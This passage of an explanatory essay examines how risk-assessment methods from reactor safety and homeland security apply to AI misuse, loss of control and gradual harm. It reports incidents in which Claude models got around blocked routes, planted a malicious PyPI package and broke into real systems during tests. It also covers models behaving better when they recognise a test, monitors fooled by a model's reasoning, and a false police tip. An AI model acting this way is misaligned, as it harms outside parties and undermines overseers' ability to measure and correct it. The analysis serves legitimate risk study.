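The decision can depend on a single entry in the table. If the experts had put the chance of losses in the first row at 20 per cent instead of 40, the positive test would have raised the overall chance only to 9.6 per cent, and the developer would not have had to pause. The developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower number, so the choice of experts could be as contentious as the threshold.

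### The 2026 workshop

The 2026 workshop compared SaferAI's method with the Bayesian network for thresholds. Krystal Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto helped write the resulting paper, so its assessment of the field comes partly from people who developed the methods. They acknowledged that much remained unsolved.

An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at different steps may rise together. Most current models nevertheless assume that the quantities they estimate are independent. Five quantities can form 10 pairs and ten can form 45, so an analyst who tried to estimate every connection could introduce more uncertainty than the extra detail removed.

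Analysts are also losing their point of comparison. SaferAI based its estimates of attacks without AI largely on data from the previous two or three years, when few criminals used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, analysts will have no recent record of attacks without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may then be able to measure uplift only through experiments like the ones in biology.

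Participants generally expected the field to need several models. One model might suit a decision about a threshold, and another a choice between defences. Two models can also give very different totals and still lead to the same decision. If better filters would save $40 million and staff training $20 million under one model, but $4 million and $2 million under another, the filters are the better choice under both.

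How a model is used also determines which errors are tolerable. Participants thought many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound may be good enough to show that a danger deserves attention or to compare defences, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

The participants also discussed who should build the models. Some wanted AI developers to produce the basic ones and outsiders to check them. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer's model. Companies might share the structure of a model more widely than its numbers or detailed scenarios, because those could help an attacker. Participants cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example of how to share information about incidents. That system arose because companies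 hesitated to give data directly to regulators.

### Where the numerical methods came from

Jackson and colleagues trace their field to five traditions: safety engineering (including reactor safety), earlier research on catastrophic AI risk, the measurement of cybersecurity risk, Bayesian networks, and the study of intolerable risks in areas such as arms control. They do not list homeland security, and they mention terrorism studies only as one of the fields that have relied on expert judgment.

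The citations in the three methods support their account. Wisakanto and colleagues name nuclear power, aerospace and the chemical industry. Murray and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick for dividing risk into its components, and the nuclear industry for expert elicitation. They also cite Paté-Cornell, but the work they cite dates from 1996, six years before she and Guikema published their model of terrorism.

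SaferAI's calculation closely resembles the DHS threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, but the resemblance is not evidence that SaferAI took anything from DHS. Cybersecurity already had a similar framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which divides risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. Analysts were already using FAIR with ranges and repeated random draws.

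The documented borrowings from homeland security and biosecurity are few and minor. SaferAI began its list of targets with the critical infrastructure sectors defined by the DHS cybersecurity agency and a similar British list. Jackson and colleagues describe the oversight of dual-use biological research as the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for abilities that could enable mass harm. Neither supplied a way to calculate a probability. ASI-PATH did draw on both fields, but Chin cites it for its recommendation that catastrophe from superintelligence should be a research priority.

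The documented evidence shows that the recent numerical methods and the 2006 bioterrorism assessment both descend from reactor safety, but not that the AI methods came by way of homeland security. Informal influence is still possible, since researchers may not cite everything that shaped their thinking. Barrett's fault tree and Ackerman's benchmark remain much better evidence for the homeland security route.

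Reactor-safety tools do not by themselves account for attackers who respond to defences, a problem DHS and its reviewers had argued over. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues still listed it as an open problem for AI, because most of the new models show one likely attack against one fixed set of defences.

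## Which inherited assumptions fit AI

Engineers and security analysts developed these methods for reactors and terrorist attacks, so the methods depend on assumptions about where a threat comes from and how it causes harm. Many AI risk models contain the same assumptions, whether their designers learned them from homeland security or nuclear engineering. The seven most important assumptions generally fit misuse best and harm that accumulates over time worst.

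### A threat from outside the system

The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula has one term for the attackers and another for the defences. Separating the two made sense for DHS because most terrorists were outside the ports and buildings they might attack. It also suits most misuse of AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious software is outside the victim's network, so an analyst can estimate the criminal's skill separately from the network's weaknesses.

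Loss of control is different because the AI may be inside the system that needs protection. If a company uses an AI agent to watch its network for intruders and the agent starts deleting files, the agent is both the threat and part of the defence. Accumulating harm may involve no attacker at all. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether a policy proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor. A risk model whose only actors are human attackers leaves out loss of control.

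### Component, adversary or neither?

In 2026, some AI systems caused trouble in ways that resembled neither a component failure, such as a stuck valve, nor an attack by an adversary, such as a terrorist.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was instructed to find a hidden piece of data and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

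Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for its attacks. Anthropic then restarted the model from several points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In its reruns, by contrast, it became much less likely to attack once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

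When something blocked the models in these incidents, they looked for another route, which a valve does not do. But Anthropic found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so they were also unlike terrorists. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, which had minimal effects on the outside world. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

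A valve also works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but some models behave better when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic found a moderate effect of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, according to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model had shown so many signs of recognising the tests that Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect its behaviour in real use.

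Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of real tasks, but in only 0.1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 1%) = 0.19 per cent, about a fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Anthropic considered this problem manageable for Opus 4.6 because it had also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

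These models are best treated as neither components nor adversaries. Unlike components, they have no fixed failure rate, because the rate changes with the restrictions and with how real the situation looks. But information can make some of them safer, as it did with Opus 4.7, whereas a terrorist already knows that an attack is unauthorised. Treating a model as an adversary gives an upper limit on the risk, but, like assuming the worst of terrorists, it could lead a developer to spend heavily on preventing something the model was unlikely to do.

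A team of AI agents can also cause harm when no agent has malfunctioned or turned hostile. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to favour.

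One study compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing a single agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

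Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. That figure may be too high because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each program had performed, although it had to support its labels with quotations. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

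### Chains of stages

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment divided an attack into stages, some of which gave the authorities a chance to stop it. If every stage is necessary, blocking any one of them prevents the attack. AI developers rely on the same logic when they stop a chatbot from explaining one critical step in making a weapon.

This assumption fits misuse as long as the attackers cannot switch to another method. Suppose they can try three independent methods of completing a stage, each of which works half the time. Blocking one method lowers their chance of completing the stage only from 87.5 to 75 per cent.

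Mythos 5 got past a similar obstacle. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and first tried to pay for a phone number to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Blocking that service too might only have delayed the model. Cutting off the internet would have stopped it, because every later step required a connection. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if it had isolated the exercises as intended. For both misuse and loss of control, blocking a stage is most valuable when that stage has no substitute.

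Accumulating harm seldom has a single stage at which it can be stopped. If a thousand organisations each hand a few decisions to AI, persuading one of them to stop removes about a thousandth of the problem. Chin distinguishes linear risks, which follow a direct path from cause to harm, from non-linear ones, which involve feedback loops and cascades. In a highly optimised supply chain, for example, a minor disruption could spread until the whole chain collapsed, even if each company had behaved sensibly.

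### Independent stages

Fault trees are simplest to calculate when the failures in them are independent, and most current models of AI risk assume independence too.

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent:

P(all five succeed) = 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 3%

Now suppose that one shared factor decides every step, such as whether the attackers have got around the safeguards on a capable AI model. They either succeed at all five steps or fail at all five:

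P(all five succeed) = 0.5, or 50%

Each step has the same probability in both cases, so an analyst who asked experts about the steps one at a time could not tell the cases apart. Even occasional dependence can greatly increase the overall chance. If a shared factor decides the outcome of a fifth of attacks and the steps are independent in the rest, the overall chance is (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.03125) = 12.5 per cent, four times the chance if the steps were always independent.

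Dependence instead lowers the overall risk when one success is enough to cause harm. If five attackers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of breaking into a network, the chance that at least one gets in is about 97 per cent. If they all rely on the same software flaw, and that flaw has a 50 per cent chance of existing, the chance that at least one gets in is only 50 per cent. An analyst therefore can't correct for dependence by raising every estimate.

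When someone misuses AI to carry out an attack, the stages of the attack often depend on the same model, because it can advise the attacker at every stage. The hands-on stages probably depend on the model less than the planning does.

In loss of control, a dangerous action and the failure to notice it can have the same cause. Anthropic checked whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1 per cent of tasks and its monitor usually misses 10 per cent of problems. If the two are independent, one problem in every 1,000 tasks goes undetected. But if the model acts dangerously only when its reasoning contains a convincing excuse, and the monitor misses 80 per cent of those cases, eight problems in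 every 1,000 tasks go undetected.

Adding a different kind of safeguard may help more than duplicating an existing one. Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, including the one that misled the reasoning monitor. Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers that ran on the same model as the rest of the team did not reliably make the team safer, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

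When harm accumulates, the danger often comes mainly from the connections between institutions. For example, if AI drives local newspapers out of business, voters may be less likely to notice when officials hand their decisions to AI.

### Scenarios listed in advance

Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk starts with a list of scenarios, which is hard to complete for a technology people can use for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues consider the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue a good starting point for cyberattacks, but know of no equivalent for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

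Lists of forbidden actions have the same weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website contained no description. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

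A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because anything left out by mistake would have stayed off limits, but it would also have prevented many harmless tasks.

Anthropic's tests before releasing Mythos 5 did not anticipate the PyPI incident either. The company had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits, but it has since added one. Incidents can shrink Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category in this way, but only after something has gone wrong.

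The incidents can also be hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four. A later scan of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company's October report gives neither the number of milder incidents nor the number of records it reviewed. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often the milder incidents happen.

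A better-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

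Analysts can name the broad trends behind accumulating harm but cannot list all the ways those trends might combine. Chin observes that people often neglect second-order effects. For example, an analyst might list mass unemployment caused by AI but omit the political instability that follows it.

### The pace of change

A reactor keeps much the same design for years, and DHS planned to repeat its bioterrorism assessment every two years. An assessment of AI can go out of date much faster. If the number of attacks that AI makes possible doubled every six months, a two-year-old estimate would be too low by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, and a three-month-old estimate by a factor of about 1.4.

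A new model can also be safer than the one before it. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because the test is a simulation. Whether a new model is safer or more dangerous, its release is a better reason to repeat an assessment than a scheduled date.

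Jackson and colleagues describe several ways to account for change. Analysts could update their models frequently, build changes over time into them, or use agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many attackers and defenders responding to one another. More realistic models require many more estimates. Participants in the 2026 workshop also worried that the people who build risk models and test AI had too few resources to keep pace.

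Harm may accumulate slowly even when AI improves quickly, and regular assessments can miss it. If officials hand another 3 per cent of their decisions to AI each year, each annual review will show little change, yet after 20 years they will have handed over 60 per cent. Reviewers would see the trend more easily if they compared each year with a fixed starting date.

### A baseline without AI

Gryphon's 2016 study had a clear baseline, the natural strains. Randomised trials of AI also have a clear baseline, but records of real attacks are less helpful. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

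Suppose a type of attack would cost victims $10 million a year if nobody used AI. It cost $16 million last year, when some criminals used AI, and $24 million this year. AI has multiplied the damage by 2.4, but an analyst who uses last year as the baseline will calculate a factor of 1.5.

Developers can make a related mistake if they compare each new model only with those already available. Five releases that each increased the risk by 20 per cent would each look modest, but together they would multiply it by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

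The risk of losing control of AI is always zero without AI, so a no-AI baseline doesn't help in choosing a safeguard. It is more useful to compare different ways of using the same AI. Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent as the baseline for a team of agents, which let them measure how much of the gap between the two each change closed.

Accumulating harm is the hardest case, because nobody can observe the same society without AI. Researchers might compare countries that adopt AI at different times, but countries trade with one another and share news and software, so the effects would spread to the late adopters.

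### Harm as one event

A fault tree has a single top event, and the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula counts the loss from a successful attack. Both suit a biological attack or an AI system's sudden seizure of power, but they are less suitable for gradual harm.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing dangers into accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step before the harm. They proposed also examining structural risks, which come from the incentives and circumstances in which people make decisions. Their historical example was Europe's railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables put pressure on governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely. That pressure may have helped start and widen the war, and it required neither misuse nor an accident. AI could have a similar effect if it helped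 countries find one another's hidden nuclear weapons, because a government that feared losing its weapons might use them first.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A sudden takeover by a superintelligence would be decisive. In an accumulative catastrophe, problems such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Most of the cause would be the earlier weakening rather than the final shock.

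*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, proposes a way that people could permanently lose their influence. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would need people's cooperation less and have less reason to serve their interests. Competition would push each to adopt AI even if they would all prefer to slow down. The changes could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to weaken labour laws.

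A simple equation shows how damage could accumulate without any large event. Let H be the damage to a country's institutions, a the new damage each year, and r the share of existing damage that people repair each year:

Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − r) × Hₜ + a

Suppose H starts at zero, a is 2, and the institutions can't recover once H reaches 50. If people repair 10 per cent of the damage each year, H never rises above 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. If they repair only 2 per cent, H rises towards 100 and passes 50 in the 35th year. An analyst who looked each year for a single event that caused 50 units of damage would never find one.

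The equation also shows where sceptics can object. People can vote, strike, sue and pass new laws, and they have adapted to disruptive technologies before. The pessimistic argument depends on AI weakening people's ability to repair damage, and nobody has reliable estimates of how fast that would happen. Structural risks that don't fit a fault tree can therefore still be modelled with other mathematics, but analysts have to measure the health of institutions as well as the chance of an attack.

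The table compares the seven assumptions across the three kinds of danger.

| Assumption | Misuse | Loss of control | Accumulating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is a person outside the system | Usually true | False, because the AI may be inside it | Often false, because there may be no attacker |
| Blocking one stage helps | True if the stage has no substitute | True if the stage has no substitute | Seldom true |
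| The stages are independent | Doubtful, because one model can help with all of them | Doubtful, because one error can also mislead the monitor | False, because institutions affect one another |
| Analysts can list the scenarios | Partly true, especially for cyberattacks | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Capabilities change slowly | False | False | False, though the harm itself may be slow |
| Analysts can measure a baseline without AI | True in trials, but harder with records of real attacks | True but unhelpful, because the baseline is zero | False, because there is no comparable society |
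| Harm arrives as one event | Usually true, except for many small attacks | True of a sudden takeover | False |

### Hazard analysis of whole systems

For non-linear and structural risks, Chin recommends techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that accidents can result from poor control even when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

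1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each instruction or action could be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful in itself, badly timed, or too short or too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the sepsis experiment, the loss is a patient's death, and the dangerous condition is software that sends patients with sepsis home. The manager assigns each programmer a part of the program, but nobody is specifically assigned to report how the finished program treats patients. The manager may therefore never order a fix, even though every programmer has done what the manager asked. An analyst could include the missing report in a fault tree, but would first have to think of it. An analyst using STPA is more likely to do so, because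 the method involves identifying what information each decision-maker needs.

Srinivasan and colleagues' most reliable remedy changed the control structure, although they did not use STPA. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and appointed one programmer to enforce it, with authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. In the news task, it did the same for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap. A group chat was much less reliable. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models might respond differently.

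STPA does not produce probabilities, so an analyst who finds 50 unsafe actions still has to decide which to prevent first. Analysts can combine it with PRA, using STPA to find the dangers and PRA to rank them. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and her co-authors examined both kinds of technique and recommended firm guarantees against wholly unacceptable events, with probabilities for the other risks.

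STPA also works best when somebody has the authority and desire to correct the control structure. That is more likely in a company that runs a team of AI agents than in gradual disempowerment, where the governments and companies that would have to make the correction benefit from replacing people.

### Why an imperfect model can still help

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems but still argue for quantitative models. They think building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it makes people state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing and which steps are hardest for an attacker. Experts who give only an overall opinion also make assumptions, but other people can't easily see them. Someone who calls a five-step attack "very unlikely" may be treating the steps as independent without realising it.

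An explicit model also lets officials check whether their choice of safeguard depends on a doubtful assumption. In the five-step example, suppose they can afford only one of two safeguards. The first is to train the AI model to refuse more requests, which lowers the chance of success at each step from 50 to 40 per cent. The second is to screen orders for a necessary material, which stops half the attackers who would otherwise succeed, whatever help they get from AI.

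| Safeguard | Chance of a successful attack if the steps are independent | Chance if one shared factor decides every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 50% |
| Train the AI to refuse more requests | 1.0% | 40% |
| Screen orders for the material | 1.6% | 25% |

Training is the better choice if the steps are independent; otherwise, screening is. Officials who saw only the first column could choose wrongly, but a critic who saw the model could identify the independence assumption and recalculate. If one AI model can help with every step, the answer may be closer to the second column, which favours safeguards that don't rely on the AI.

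Jackson and colleagues suggest doing this kind of check routinely, by varying each input to see which ones change the result. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less.

This defence is weaker when officials must divide a budget between different kinds of danger. A model of biological attacks can rank safeguards against those attacks, but it doesn't cover a gradual loss of human influence, and readers may take the omission to mean the risk is small. Listing that risk as "not estimated" would at least make clear that nobody had found it to be zero.
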